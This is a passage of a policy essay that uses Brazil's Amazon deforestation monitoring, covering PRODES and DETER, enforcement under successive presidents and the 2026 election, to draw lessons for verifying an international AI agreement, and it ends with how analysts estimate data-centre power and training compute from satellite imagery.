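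One gang is little evidence of how common this was, but the case shows that evasion was worth paying for and that people living nearby noticed what the satellites had missed. An AI agreement would need similar witnesses, most likely employees who could report a hidden project without ruining themselves.

AI companies are also much better able than ranchers to work around a threshold. In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of AI chips above certain speeds. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, whose slower connections between chips kept them within the limits. A year later the Commerce Department rewrote the rules to cover them. Nvidia's workaround was legal, and nobody needed statistics to discover it because the company advertised the chips, but a developer that split a training run to stay below a FLOP cap would not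 advertise it.

### Logging and fire

A landholder who cannot fell a whole forest at once can sell the valuable trees and let fire through the rest over several dry seasons until the land becomes pasture. PRODES, the annual survey, counts the land only at the end of that process, so in principle this is a slow way around it. According to Almeida and colleagues, PRODES has put such cases in a separate class, deforestation by progressive degradation, since 2022.

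*A large net carbon loss attributed to anthropogenic and natural disturbances* used repeated laser scans from aircraft to measure forest height in 99 strips along the southern edge of the Amazon between 2016 and 2018. People had cleared 0.7% of the area, logged another 0.7% and burned 2.8%. Logging and fire, which degrade forest without clearing it, together affected five times as much forest as clearing did. According to the University of Cambridge's *Fire in the Brazilian Amazon*, degradation released at least as much carbon as deforestation between 2001 and 2018, yet it barely features in forest policy.

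There is only weak evidence that landholders turned to degradation because clearing had become riskier. The area covered by DETER's degradation alerts fell from about 22,900 square kilometres in 2016 to 11,100 in 2018, fluctuated until 2023, and rose by 271% in 2024. Leal Filho et al. found no trend in the series, although nine years is a short series for a trend test. Imazon, which uses its own method, found a similar jump, from 6,092 square kilometres in 2023 to 36,379 in 2024. The jump came while enforcement was tightening and clearing was falling, as it would if landholders were switching to degradation, but that year's drought is enough to explain it. Mongabay reported that fires had spread into areas that are usually too humid to burn.

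The official clearing rate reflected little of this. *Forest degradation is undermining progress on deforestation in the Amazon* (2025) reports that clearing fell 27.5% in 2024, to its lowest level in a decade. A government judging itself by that figure alone would have considered 2024 a success, although it was one of the worst recent years for the forest.

Penalties for degradation are also hard to impose. Fires in tropical forest burn low, often under the canopy, and the trees may not die until a year or two later. By then inspectors can hardly tell who lit the fire, or whether it escaped from a neighbour's pasture. Agência FAPESP, the news service of São Paulo's research foundation, reports that the scientists behind the 2025 paper list accountability among the unsolved problems.

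### Cloudy months, other regions and paperwork

Landholders who understood DETER could have felled trees between December and March, when cloud hides most of the Amazon from its cameras, with a good chance of finishing before any officer arrived. Leal Filho et al. describe this gap in coverage but give no evidence that clearing moved into it. A large shift is also doubtful because wood felled in the rains is hard to burn until it dries. Clearing in the cloudy months would not distort the annual rate much anyway, because PRODES would detect the bare ground in the next dry season.

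Limits in the data make it hard to rule out that clearing moved to other regions. The most likely destination was the Cerrado, a savanna of almost 2 million square kilometres south and east of the Amazon, where the Forest Code lets owners clear much more of a property and the Soy Moratorium did not apply. Richards and colleagues mention rising deforestation in other parts of Brazil as suggestive evidence of such a shift. But INPE began systematic monitoring outside the Amazon only in 2016. It later mapped the earlier years in two-year steps up to 2012 and split each total equally between the two years, which blurs any sudden jump after 2008.

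The evidence is better for neighbouring countries. Kalamandeen and colleagues found that Brazil's share of the area in deforestation hotspots, or clusters of unusually heavy loss, fell from 99.5% in 2001–2007 to 64% in 2008–2014. A hotspot in Bolivia's Santa Cruz region grew from about 300 to about 9,560 square kilometres, much of it linked to soy, and the researchers suggest that the Moratorium may have pushed some soy farming there. A new hotspot in Peru probably had local causes, including palm oil and a new highway.

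These shares overstate the possible displacement, because Brazil's own hotspots were shrinking. Of every 100 hectares lost in 2001–2007, about 90 were in Brazil and about 10 in neighbouring countries. Afterwards loss fell by 49.5% in Brazil and rose by 35% elsewhere, so for each of those 100 hectares, Brazil lost about 45 fewer and its neighbours about 3 more. Even if Brazilian enforcement had caused the entire rise abroad, that rise would have offset less than a tenth of Brazil's reduction. Enforcement in only part of the Amazon still left much more forest standing overall.

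False property records protect the person behind the clearing but, unlike the other adaptations, do not hide the clearing itself. The front men in Pará did this with forged papers, but the CAR makes milder versions easy because landholders draw their own boundaries. Someone who wants a loan could split a farm into two registrations, clear one and borrow against the other. Satellite studies cannot show how often this happens because they measure tree cover, not registrations.

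The date of a clearing matters as well. Banks disregard clearing before August 2019, for example, so a landholder gains if INPE changes a patch's date to before then. Disputes are now more often about when the forest was cleared than whether it was. When users contested patches, INPE changed the date in 43% of cases up to 2024, far more often than it deleted the patch. Many of these corrections were presumably deserved.

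### Separating the measure from the penalty

Richards and colleagues concluded that the harder the government enforces with PRODES, the less accurately PRODES will measure deforestation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people are rewarded or punished according to it. They proposed using finer images, extending monitoring to regrowth, dry forest and degradation, and separating the system that measures forest loss from the one used to punish it.

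Brazil came close to this arrangement in 2004, when DETER guided the inspectors and PRODES supplied the statistics. Since then it has moved steadily away from it, first with credit restrictions in 2008, then with remote embargoes and the bank rule of 2024. There are good reasons for this. PRODES is the most accurate map available, and the government already pays for it. Without it, IBAMA would lose the evidence behind its remote embargoes, and banks would need another map to screen borrowers. The government would also find it hard to defend in public a promise not to act on illegal clearings when it knew exactly where they were.

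A strict separation is therefore not worthwhile, at least in Brazil, but a partial one would be easy. Analysts could check a random sample of places each year against high-resolution images and use the results only to estimate how much clearing the official map misses. Nobody could adapt to the sample without knowing which places were in it. GFC happened to serve this purpose in the Richards study. It could reveal a gap because the government did not use it to fine people.

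The same difficulty would arise under an AI agreement. If inspectors visited only sites that used more than a certain amount of electricity, developers would have a reason to build smaller sites, and the number of large ones would fall whether or not total computing did. The parties could keep a second measure that triggers no penalty, such as an estimate of all the AI chips sold and installed, and check whether the two measures diverge. But the promise not to punish would be hard to believe. Brazil can let a few uncounted clearings pass for the sake of good statistics, but a state that found a forbidden training run in its research sample would surely act on it, and the other side would know that in advance.

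### After the upgrades

INPE adopted the first of the two remedies. The finer version of DETER and the wider coverage of PRODES closed some of the gaps that Richards and colleagues had described, but not the gap in monitoring regrowth.

The rules that base penalties on the data have changed much less. INPE's 2026 guide tells users not to judge a property by patches between 1 and 6.25 hectares. Slaughterhouses that have promised federal prosecutors not to buy cattle from newly cleared farms apply the same 6.25-hectare limit in the Amazon. Banks disregard up to 6.25 hectares of clearing per property if no embargo is in force. If a farmer cleared 25 hectares in five separate 5-hectare patches, INPE would map all five, but none would appear in the layer it recommends for checking properties. INPE can add a patch to that layer if it later grows past the limit, so the loophole works only for patches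 that stay small and separate.

INPE keeps the old line to maintain a consistent series, and also because small patches near a boundary are easy to assign to the wrong farm. The CAR's boundaries are so imprecise that INPE ignores any overlap that lies entirely within 60 metres of a property's edge.

There is little sign that clearing has shifted to small patches again. Global Forest Watch divided the Maryland data for the Brazilian Amazon into patches above and below 6.25 hectares, leaving out losses from fire. Between 2024 and 2025, loss fell by 39% in the larger patches and by 43% in the smaller ones. If landholders had been clearing smaller patches to stay below the limit, loss in those patches should have fallen less. The total fell by 41% in the Maryland data and by 12% in PRODES, whereas after 2008 the official record fell faster than the independent one. The two records cover different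 twelve-month periods, which could explain part of the difference, and one year of data is not enough for a firm conclusion.

The European Union's rules on imports linked to deforestation, due to apply from 30 December 2026, should allow a clearer test of whether landholders choose the size of their clearings to suit the rules they face. The EU limit is half a hectare for land cleared after 2020, so farmers who sell to Europe will have reason to avoid clearings that Brazilian banks and slaughterhouses ignore. If landholders do adapt in this way, exporters' clearings should shrink or stop in the next few years, while those of farmers who sell only in Brazil stay much the same.

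## When governments stopped acting on the alerts

Ranchers have a reason to hide a clearing only if somebody is likely to punish them for it, and from 2019 to 2022 punishment became much less likely. INPE kept recording forest loss, with newer satellites than before, but the federal government did less and less about it, and the official deforestation rate climbed to its highest level in fifteen years. The rate fell to the lowest on record after a new government began acting on the alerts again. This is the closest Brazil has come to a test of what detection achieves when the government stops responding.

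### The series by presidency

*What's the deforestation rate in the Amazon?* (Butler, 2023) lists INPE's yearly rates from 1988 to 2022. The table groups these rates by president and adds INPE's later figures. PRODES years start in August, so when a president takes office in January, the first PRODES year of the term includes five months of the previous government.

| President | PRODES years | Average per year (km²) | Highest year | Lowest year |
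|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, first two terms | 2003–2010 | 15,687 | 27,772 (2004) | 7,000 (2010) |
| Dilma Rousseff | 2011–2016 | 5,999 | 7,893 (2016) | 4,571 (2012) |
| Michel Temer | 2017–2018 | 7,242 | 7,536 (2018) | 6,947 (2017) |
| Jair Bolsonaro | 2019–2022 | 11,403 | 13,038 (2021) | 10,129 (2019) |
| Lula, third term | 2023–2026 | 6,178 | 9,064 (2023) | 3,335 (2026, estimate) |

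Clearing rose by 65% between 2012 and 2018, before Bolsonaro took office, and by another 73% between 2018 and 2021. In Lula's third term it fell every year, to 9,064 square kilometres in 2023, 6,518 in 2024, 5,796 in 2025 and 3,335 in 2026.

News reports measure these changes from different years. *Brazil says Amazon deforestation fell to the lowest level since 1988* (Sá Pessoa, 2026) reports that clearing rose by about 60% under Bolsonaro and has fallen by 71% under Lula. The 60% matches a comparison of Bolsonaro's four years with the four before them, and the 71% is measured from 2022. *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon falls to its lowest year on record* (Ritchie, 2026) gives a fall of roughly three-quarters, which is right if measured from the 2021 peak, more than a year before Lula returned to office.

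The 2026 figure is an estimate based on the part of the region where INPE expects nearly all the clearing. INPE normally publishes the final rate in the first half of the next year, and past revisions have been small. INPE's *A taxa consolidada de desmatamento para os nove estados da Amazônia Legal* (2025) raised the 2024 estimate by 3.66%, and the 2019 estimate rose by a similar amount, from 9,762 to 10,129. The 2025 estimate seems to have been revised slightly down. INPE's *Brasil alcança menores taxas de desmatamento da série histórica na Amazônia* (2026) puts the fall from 2025 to 2026 at 41.8%, which implies a final 2025 rate of about 5,730. The 2026 estimate would have to rise by 37% to reach the previous record low, set in 2012. That is far more than these past revisions, so the new record should stand.

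Like the official rate generally, the estimate leaves out small cleared patches and degraded forest. According to Sá Pessoa, degradation affects about 40% of the Amazon. The count also stopped on 31 July, so it excludes the fires reported since September (EconoTimes, *Brazil Estimates Amazon Deforestation Fell 41.8% to a Record Low*, 2026).

### The dismissal of INPE's director

In the first four months of 2019, DETER's alerts covered about a third less land than a year earlier, but cloud makes the alerts unreliable in those months. From May to July, they covered 2.4 times as much land as in the same months of 2018. In July alone they covered 2,255 square kilometres, up from 596 the year before.

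On 19 July Bolsonaro told foreign journalists he believed INPE's figures were false and suggested its director, the physicist Ricardo Galvão, might be working for a non-governmental organisation. Galvão publicly defended the data and called the president's behaviour cowardly. The government dismissed him on 2 August.

Ricardo Salles, the environment minister, made the more technical argument that monthly alerts were a poor basis for comparisons and that some of the clearings in the June alerts had happened earlier. His argument had some merit, since INPE itself does not treat the area of its alerts as a measure of deforestation. But PRODES data soon settled the dispute. *A volta do desmatamento* (Pivetta, 2020) reports that the final rate for 2019 was 34% above the 2018 rate and the highest since 2008.

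INPE kept publishing after Galvão left, though the government had some control over timing. Associated Press' *Brazil's Amazon deforestation surges to worst in 15 years* (2021) noted that INPE's report for 2021 was dated 27 October, before the UN climate talks in Glasgow began. The government released it on 18 November, after the talks had ended. At Glasgow, Brazil had promised to end illegal clearing by 2028.

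Having several monitoring systems also helped. In the year to July 2021, the area of DETER's alerts fell by 5%, but PRODES showed a 20% rise and Imazon's independent alerts rose by 58%. A government could have cited the DETER figure alone as a sign of improvement for a few months, but not for longer.

A body that verified an AI agreement would need protection against the same kind of interference. If one party could remove its head, or hold back a report until a summit was over, the other would have good reason to doubt its findings. In Brazil, outsiders could download the satellite images and check the findings themselves, but much of the evidence about AI data centres would be confidential, so the protection would have to come from the rules on appointments and publication.

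### How the response weakened

IBAMA was short of inspectors before Bolsonaro took office. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that it had about 780 for the whole country, down from 1,600 ten years earlier, so most of the loss happened under previous presidents. The agency has 750 today. If the two counts are comparable, IBAMA had about as many inspectors when people were clearing 13,000 square kilometres a year as it does now, when they are clearing a quarter of that. Staff numbers therefore cannot explain the drop in clearing, but what the inspectors' superiors let them do may explain a good part of it.

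In February 2019 Salles dismissed 21 of IBAMA's 27 state superintendents at once, and many of the posts stayed empty for months. In April Bolsonaro said publicly that officers should not burn the machinery they found. A year later the government removed IBAMA's head of enforcement shortly after a large raid on illegal miners in Indigenous lands. IBAMA also stopped imposing sanctions based on satellite images alone, a tool that Sá Pessoa describes as widely seen as the most effective.

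The Climate Observatory, a network of Brazilian environmental groups, calculated from federal budget records that IBAMA had used only about 41% of its enforcement budget for 2021. The network campaigned against the government, but anyone could check the records. It is harder to blame austerity for unspent money than for a small budget.

The rule that did most damage to fines was a decree of April 2019. It required IBAMA to offer everyone it fined a conciliation hearing, where they could pay at a discount, convert the fine into environmental work or contest it. Cases were suspended until the hearing took place. The rule came into force in October 2019, and Human Rights Watch found that IBAMA had held only five hearings by the following May. The agency was issuing thousands of fines a year, so nearly all of them were on hold. They still appeared in the statistics, but the people who received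 them had little reason to worry.

In April 2021 another rule required a supervisor's approval before an inspector could open a case. Hundreds of IBAMA staff signed a letter saying the change had halted enforcement.

How much land escaped any response is uncertain. Regeneration International's *Amazon Deforestation Declines As Brazil Reduces Forest Loss Nationwide* (2026), a reposted Mongabay article, gives figures from MapBiomas, a Brazilian mapping network. Enforcement actions or clearing permits covered only 5% of the land cleared in Brazil in 2019, but 65% of the land cleared from 2019 to 2025. The comparison isn't quite fair, because agencies have had years to catch up with the older clearings. It is more useful as evidence that agencies can still respond years later.

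### The government's own reasons

Bolsonaro had promised during his campaign to end what he called an industry of fines. He thought IBAMA harassed farmers and small miners who were trying to make a living in one of the poorest parts of the country. He also thought foreign governments used the forest as a pretext to interfere in Brazil's affairs and hold back its agriculture. He had a personal grievance as well, since an IBAMA officer had fined him in 2012 for fishing in a protected area on the coast of Rio de Janeiro state.

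His ministers presented conciliation as a way to clear a backlog of disputes and collect some money. Offenders did pay few of their fines, and a discount for prompt payment might well have helped. But conciliation also stopped each case until a hearing that the agency had no capacity to hold.

Salles also argued that Brazil should give legal titles to people who had settled on public land, because the state could then hold a known owner to the Forest Code. This would help when IBAMA cannot identify who is responsible for a clearing. But giving titles to people who cleared public forest illegally also rewards them, and gives others reason to expect the same.

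Salles spoke more bluntly at a cabinet meeting in April 2020, urging his colleagues to loosen environmental rules while the press was busy with Covid-19. A Supreme Court justice released a video of the meeting a month later. Readers can fairly judge the other justifications in light of his remarks.

### Soldiers in place of inspectors

Bolsonaro did send in the armed forces in August 2019, after fires in the Amazon had caused an international outcry. They returned for a second operation from May 2020 to April 2021, and again for some weeks later that year. The vice-president, Hamilton Mourão, a retired general, led the effort. The stated reason for using the army was that it had the people, aircraft and boats that IBAMA lacked.

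Clearing reached 10,851 square kilometres in the PRODES year that ended in July 2020 and 13,038 in the next year, most of which fell within the second operation. It might have risen further without the soldiers, and nobody has a good way to rule that out. But soldiers were a poor substitute for IBAMA's officers because they cannot issue environmental fines or embargoes. They still needed those officers, whom a decree placed under military coordination during the operations. The army's presence made a visit from someone in uniform more likely but did little to raise the chance of a penalty.

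### What survived and what did not

The public data survived best. Bolsonaro's government replaced INPE's director but did not take the maps offline or change the method, and new satellites and radar came into use during his term. Outsiders already had copies of the old maps, and banks, exporters and foreign governments relied on PRODES, so interference would have been easy to notice.

Career staff also stayed in the civil service, although not in their posts. Brazilian civil servants have strong protection against dismissal, so the government could move experienced officers out of enforcement but could rarely dismiss them. In 2023 many of them returned to their old work. Hugo Loss, who had lost his job coordinating operations after the raids of 2020, came back to run them. If these officers had left for private companies, rebuilding the agency would have taken years. Galvão also returned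 to public office, as head of the national research council.

The courts did a good deal to restrain the government, but they acted slowly and could not send inspectors to Altamira themselves. In May 2021 a Supreme Court justice suspended IBAMA's president from office and authorised an investigation of Salles over illegal timber exports, and Salles resigned a month later. In 2022 the court ordered the government to reactivate the Amazon Fund, which pays for forest protection and whose foreign donors had frozen their payments. But a lawsuit over the abandoned plan against deforestation was not decided until March 2024, more than a year after a new government had revived the plan.

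A president or minister directly controls the parts that failed: the plan itself, the choice of senior managers, the handling of fines, the remote embargoes and the decision to spend the budget. Weakening them did not require Congress to change the law.

The Soy Moratorium does not fit this pattern. The traders' pact outlasted Bolsonaro's government, which disliked it. It broke down in 2026, under a president who supports forest protection, because a state government had made it expensive. A system with several independent parts is harder for one government to dismantle, but each part has its own opponents.

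For an AI agreement, the equivalent of INPE's archive would be records held by several parties, such as satellite images and records of chip shipments. A government that lost interest in an agreement could stop inspections within weeks, but it could not erase records that others already had. A later government that reversed course could at least find out what had happened in between. Brazil could still embargo land in 2024 that had been cleared in 2020, but after a similar delay, any harm from a model trained in breach of an agreement would already have been done.

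### The reversal from 2023

Lula took office in January 2023 and immediately revived the federal plan against Amazon clearing, known by its Portuguese initials as the PPCDAm, which his first government had launched in 2004 and Bolsonaro's had shelved. Marina Silva returned as environment minister. João Paulo Capobianco, her deputy during the first plan, returned with her and has since succeeded her. The government scrapped the conciliation rule on its first day. Over the following months it restored remote embargoes, brought back the list of priority municipalities and funded those that cut clearing. In late 2024, farm lenders received the new instructions on checking PRODES.

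The official rate for 2023 fell by 21.8%, which understates how sharp the turn was, because the PRODES year began in August 2022. The monthly alerts in Butler's table separate the two governments:

| Period | Alerts (km²) | Same months a year earlier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–December 2022, Bolsonaro | 4,804 | 3,116 | +54% |
| January–March 2023, Lula | 845 | 941 | −10% |
| April–June 2023, Lula | 1,804 | 3,046 | −41% |

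Alerts began to change sharply in the dry season of 2023, about four months after the inauguration, as they had in 2019. Landholders may need time to believe that a government means what it says, but the simpler explanation for both years is that most people wait for the rains to end before they clear forest.

The fall was steepest where the government concentrated its effort. According to Jornal da Chapada's *Desmatamento na Amazônia tem redução de 21,8% segundo dados do Inpe* (2024), clearing dropped by 42% in the 70 priority municipalities, which had accounted for 75% of the total in 2022. That would mean clearing fell from about 8,700 to about 5,000 square kilometres in those municipalities but rose from about 2,900 to about 4,000, or nearly 40%, in the rest of the region. Some of that rise may be displacement. Some is probably chance, because places listed for unusually heavy clearing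 tend to improve relative to others anyway. These estimates assume that the newspaper's percentages come from the same data as the official rate.

Any clearing that moved in that first year did not keep the total up for long. In 2024 clearing fell by another 28%, even though IBAMA's staff stopped most field work for much of the first half of the year in a pay dispute. This is the hardest fact to explain if inspectors on the ground caused the whole decline. Remote embargoes and credit restrictions could have kept working, since they need few officers in the field. Landholders may also have expected the inspectors back soon.

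Clearing does not seem to have moved permanently from the Amazon to the Cerrado. *Deter 2025/2026* (Almeida, 2026) reports that yearly losses in the Cerrado rose from 10,689 square kilometres in 2022 to 11,012 in 2023, while the Amazon rate was falling. They then dropped to 8,174 in 2024 and 7,235 in 2025, and INPE's figure for 2026 is 5,517, the lowest in that series. Ritchie sees no sign that clearing simply moved from one region to the other, which holds for the four years together but less clearly for 2023.

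Independent mapping also shows the decline. MAAP's *Amazon Deforestation & Fire Hotspots 2025*, from a project that monitors the whole Amazon, put Brazil's primary forest loss, excluding fires, at about 5,605 square kilometres in 2025, the lowest since its records began in 2002. INPE's estimate was 5,796. The two estimates use different definitions and different twelve-month periods, so they are close partly by luck.

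### The same forest on two sides of a border

Comparing one president with another has an obvious weakness, because much else changes between governments. Burgess, Costa and Olken (2019), in *The Brazilian Amazon's Double Reversal of Fortune*, found a way to hold more of it constant. Brazil shares thousands of kilometres of forested border with its neighbours. Over a few kilometres the soil, rainfall and slope hardly change, but the law and the people who enforce it change completely. The economists used satellite data with 30-metre pixels to estimate the jump in clearing exactly at the line:

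border effect = clearing just inside Brazil − clearing just outside Brazil

A fall in beef prices or a wet year that reduced clearing everywhere would lower both terms and largely cancel out, while a change in Brazilian policy would affect only the first.

In 2000 a pixel on the Brazilian side was 37% more likely to have already lost its forest than one across the border. From 2001 to 2005 yearly clearing was more than three times as high in Brazil as across the border. The difference disappeared in 2006, just after the government introduced its plan and DETER. It came back from 2014, while Brazil was loosening its rules. Each change of direction followed a change in policy, while the terrain stayed the same.

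The gap returned in 2014, which dates the weakening of Brazilian policy to well before Bolsonaro's election, as does the PRODES series. The Forest Code of 2012 had forgiven fines for much of the older clearing, and a recession then squeezed the agencies' budgets. Bolsonaro accelerated the decline. The study appeared in 2019, too early to measure how much his government affected clearing near the border.

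The method also has limits. Most of the border is remote, and the heaviest clearing happens hundreds of kilometres away, in Pará and Mato Grosso. A policy's effect in the far west might be smaller or larger than on a ranching frontier with roads and banks. Clearing in the neighbouring countries also changes over time. For example, it rose quickly in Bolivia after 2008, which would narrow the gap even if nothing improved in Brazil. The sudden change in 2006 is harder to explain this way, since several neighbouring countries would have had to change course in the same year.

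### Other causes

High prices plausibly caused part of the rise in clearing under Bolsonaro. The price of cattle in Brazil roughly doubled between 2019 and 2021, soy became much more expensive, and a weak currency increased exporters' earnings in reais. Cattle prices fell in 2023, just as enforcement returned, which probably explains part of that year's drop in clearing. But prices are a weak explanation for the latest fall, because cattle prices recovered strongly from late 2024 and clearing kept falling. Márcio Astrini, who heads the Climate Observatory, told Sá Pessoa that agriculture had been setting production and export records while deforestation fell.

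Land speculation responds to politics as much as to the price of beef. People who clear public forest are betting that the state will eventually give them title, and the state has encouraged them. A 2009 law let occupiers claim land they had held since 2004, and a 2017 law moved the date to 2008. In December 2019 Bolsonaro proposed moving it again, to as late as 2018 for some claims. Congress let the measure lapse, but someone deciding whether to clear forest in 2020 could reasonably expect another attempt. Because the same government weakened enforcement and raised expectations of an amnesty, it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

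Elections themselves may encourage clearing. An analysis of 55 tropical countries from 2001 to 2018, summarised by the news site InfoAmazonia, found that forest loss rose in election years and that Brazil was among the countries that lost the most. The surge in alerts in late 2022 fits this pattern, as people hurried to clear land before a stricter government took office, but a record low in the year before the 2026 vote does not.

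Drought and fire affect the damage to the forest more than they affect the official deforestation rate. Fires across the Amazon affected 2.79 million hectares in 2024, when El Niño had dried the forest, and 1.51 million in 2025, according to Mongabay's *New analysis breaks down 2025 Amazon deforestation*. Clearing in Brazil fell in both years. Some of the burnt forest may still die and be counted in PRODES later, so a record low rate after a severe fire season can be followed by higher figures in later years.

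State governments also affect deforestation. Nearly half of the fall in clearing between 2004 and 2012 came from Mato Grosso, where it dropped by 93%, according to INPE slides archived by Instituto Socioambiental (2012). In 2025, while the federal government was tightening enforcement everywhere, Mato Grosso was the only one of the nine Amazon states where clearing rose, by 25%. In 2024, clearing rose by 65% in Roraima and fell by 58% in Rondônia. States license much of the clearing and run their own environmental police, so a governor can weaken or strengthen federal policy.

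Congress has opposed Lula's policy for most of his term. In November 2025 it overrode most of his vetoes of a law that loosens environmental licensing, and the lower house has passed the bill requiring notice before an embargo. If the Senate passes it too, remote embargoes could lose much of their force even without a change of president.

### The October 2026 election

INPE published the record low nine days before the presidential runoff. Lula's opponent was Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son, who had led the first round by 47% to 45%. The candidates' pledges sounded more alike than their records. Flávio Bolsonaro promised to end illegal clearing by 2029, a year ahead of the national target, and to modernise environmental law, which many environmentalists took to mean weakening it. Lula promised zero net deforestation by 2030, with new forest offsetting all losses, legal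 or illegal.

In the days after the first round, fires in the Amazon tripled from a level near the historic low, and the authorities began to investigate whether people had set them for political reasons. If so, that would suggest some landholders were already acting on the result they hoped for.

Lula won on 25 October with 51.79% of the valid votes. Bolsonaro refused to concede and asked for the result to be annulled, according to PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026). Euronews' *Lula wins Brazil election after cutting Amazon deforestation to record low* (2026) described the result as hopeful for the forest but warned that far-right gains threatened the progress. Lula had won the previous runoff, in 2022, with 50.9%. If fewer than one voter in fifty had switched to the other candidate in either runoff, Brazil would have had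 a different environmental policy.

If clearing returned from the 2026 estimate to the average under Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil would lose roughly 8,000 square kilometres more forest each year, or 32,000 over a four-year term, slightly more than the area of Belgium. A new president might not repeat that record, and the bank rule and the European import law, neither of which existed in 2019, would still deter some landholders. But the president appoints the heads of IBAMA and INPE and could drop the PPCDAm by decree. The constitution bars Lula from running again in 2030, so somebody else will then decide whether inspectors follow up INPE's alerts.

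## What can be seen of an AI data centre from outside

The European Sentinel-2 satellites, which INPE now uses for PRODES, photograph most of the world's land, and anyone can download the images for free. Analysts outside government combine them with sharper commercial images to find AI data centres and estimate how much computing each one can do. Their published work gives a fair idea of what remote monitoring could reveal under an AI agreement. An intelligence agency with its own satellites could presumably do better, but it would not publish its error ranges.

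### Equipment outside the building

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so it needs large equipment to bring power in and carry heat out, most of it outdoors. *Methodology*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units sit on the roof or beside the walls and look like boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row along the building. A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States the substation is usually an open concrete yard full of cables and metal boxes, but in China it is often inside its own building.

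*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by the Federation of American Scientists, also lists gas turbines, whose round exhaust stacks analysts can count from above. It adds that a large building with only lorries and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse.

None of these signs is conclusive. A power plant may be far from the site it supplies, and a substation next door may serve another customer. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one such building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

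Sentinel-2's 10-metre pixels can show bare ground and new roofs. Analysts need pixels of about 50 centimetres to identify most of the equipment, and 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on a cooling unit. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, which is a trivial expense for a government but a significant one for a small research group that needs many images.

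The best time to observe a data centre is during construction, when the site changes visibly as builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up steel, add a roof and install the cooling. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of computer racks the hall will hold. Once the building is finished, the cars in the car park may be the only thing that changes from one image to the next.

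Heat could show whether a finished site is running. SatVu's HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, measures heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects such images to reveal warm roofs, chillers and substations, but lists this as a subject for future research, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

### How analysts find a site

Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases or social media before looking for it. After *The New York Times* reported on Amazon's plans in Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched images of Madison County for large areas of freshly cleared land. They found some, zoomed in, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for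 a Meta site in New Albany, Ohio.

Before DETER, IBAMA depended on tips in much the same way. The method works well only when companies advertise their projects. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because many of them look like other large industrial buildings.

In the United States, permits provide much of the detail. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a company needs a permit to install them, and the application often gives their number and capacity. Backup capacity used to match a site's peak demand, which made it a good guide to the site's size, but at the largest new sites it is often much smaller than peak demand. Companies also change their plans after filing. Elsewhere, local authorities may not publish permits.

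### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI's analysts estimate a site's power mostly from its cooling. They compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the type, the floor space and the number and diameter of the fans predict fairly well how much heat a unit can remove. They then calculate

power for computing = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

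The overhead corrects for heat from lights and power supplies. The multiplier for whole-site power is 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless better information is available.

Seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each were counted at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and the model estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

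Most estimates are less exact. A cooling unit's true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. Where the analysts had another figure for computing power, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. That range makes the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because the analysts had adjusted the model using the same data. More cautiously, they say 80% of estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site estimated at 100 MW would then probably have between 71 and 140 MW.

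Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. The analysts first took the units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. The analysts caught the mistake because the figure was so unrealistic for a building of that size, but a smaller mistake of the same kind could easily go unnoticed.

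Having several sources makes it much easier to estimate a data centre's power use. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the analysts had six estimates of the power each building uses, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. They used company figures and images of the substations, turbines and cooling equipment. For a site in a secretive state, an observer might have to rely on the cooling fans alone.

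### From megawatts to a training run

Suppose a site has 100 MW for computing. A good chip of the early 2020s uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. It performs about 10^15 operations per second, and in a real training run it might achieve 40% of that. Then:

chips = 100,000,000 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 71,000

speed = 71,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP per second

time to reach 10^26 FLOP ≈ 3.5 million seconds, or about 41 days

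A 10 MW site would need ten times as long, or more than a year.

Newer chips make these times much shorter. Analysts often measure a site in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its speed. Nvidia's B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s and Huawei's Ascend 910C about 0.76, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI measures speed with 8-bit numbers, the format it believes most of the largest training runs use. In that format, an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. The power per chip in the second and third rows below follows from Epoch AI's figures for large sites that use these or similar chips.

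| Chip | Power per chip | Chips in 100 MW | Operations per second, each | Time to 10^26 at 100 MW | At 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020s, 16-bit | 1.4 kW | 71,000 | 1 × 10^15 | 41 days | 408 days |
| Nvidia B200, 8-bit | 2 kW | 50,000 | 5 × 10^15 | 12 days | 116 days |
| Huawei Ascend 910C, 8-bit | 1.5 kW | 67,000 | 1.5 × 10^15 | 29 days | 289 days |

With the B200, the site finishes about 3.5 times faster than with the older chip. Switching to the 8-bit format accounts for a factor of 2, and the better chip for the remaining 1.75. A treaty that capped training in FLOP without naming the number format would therefore leave room for a twofold disagreement even if no one cheated.

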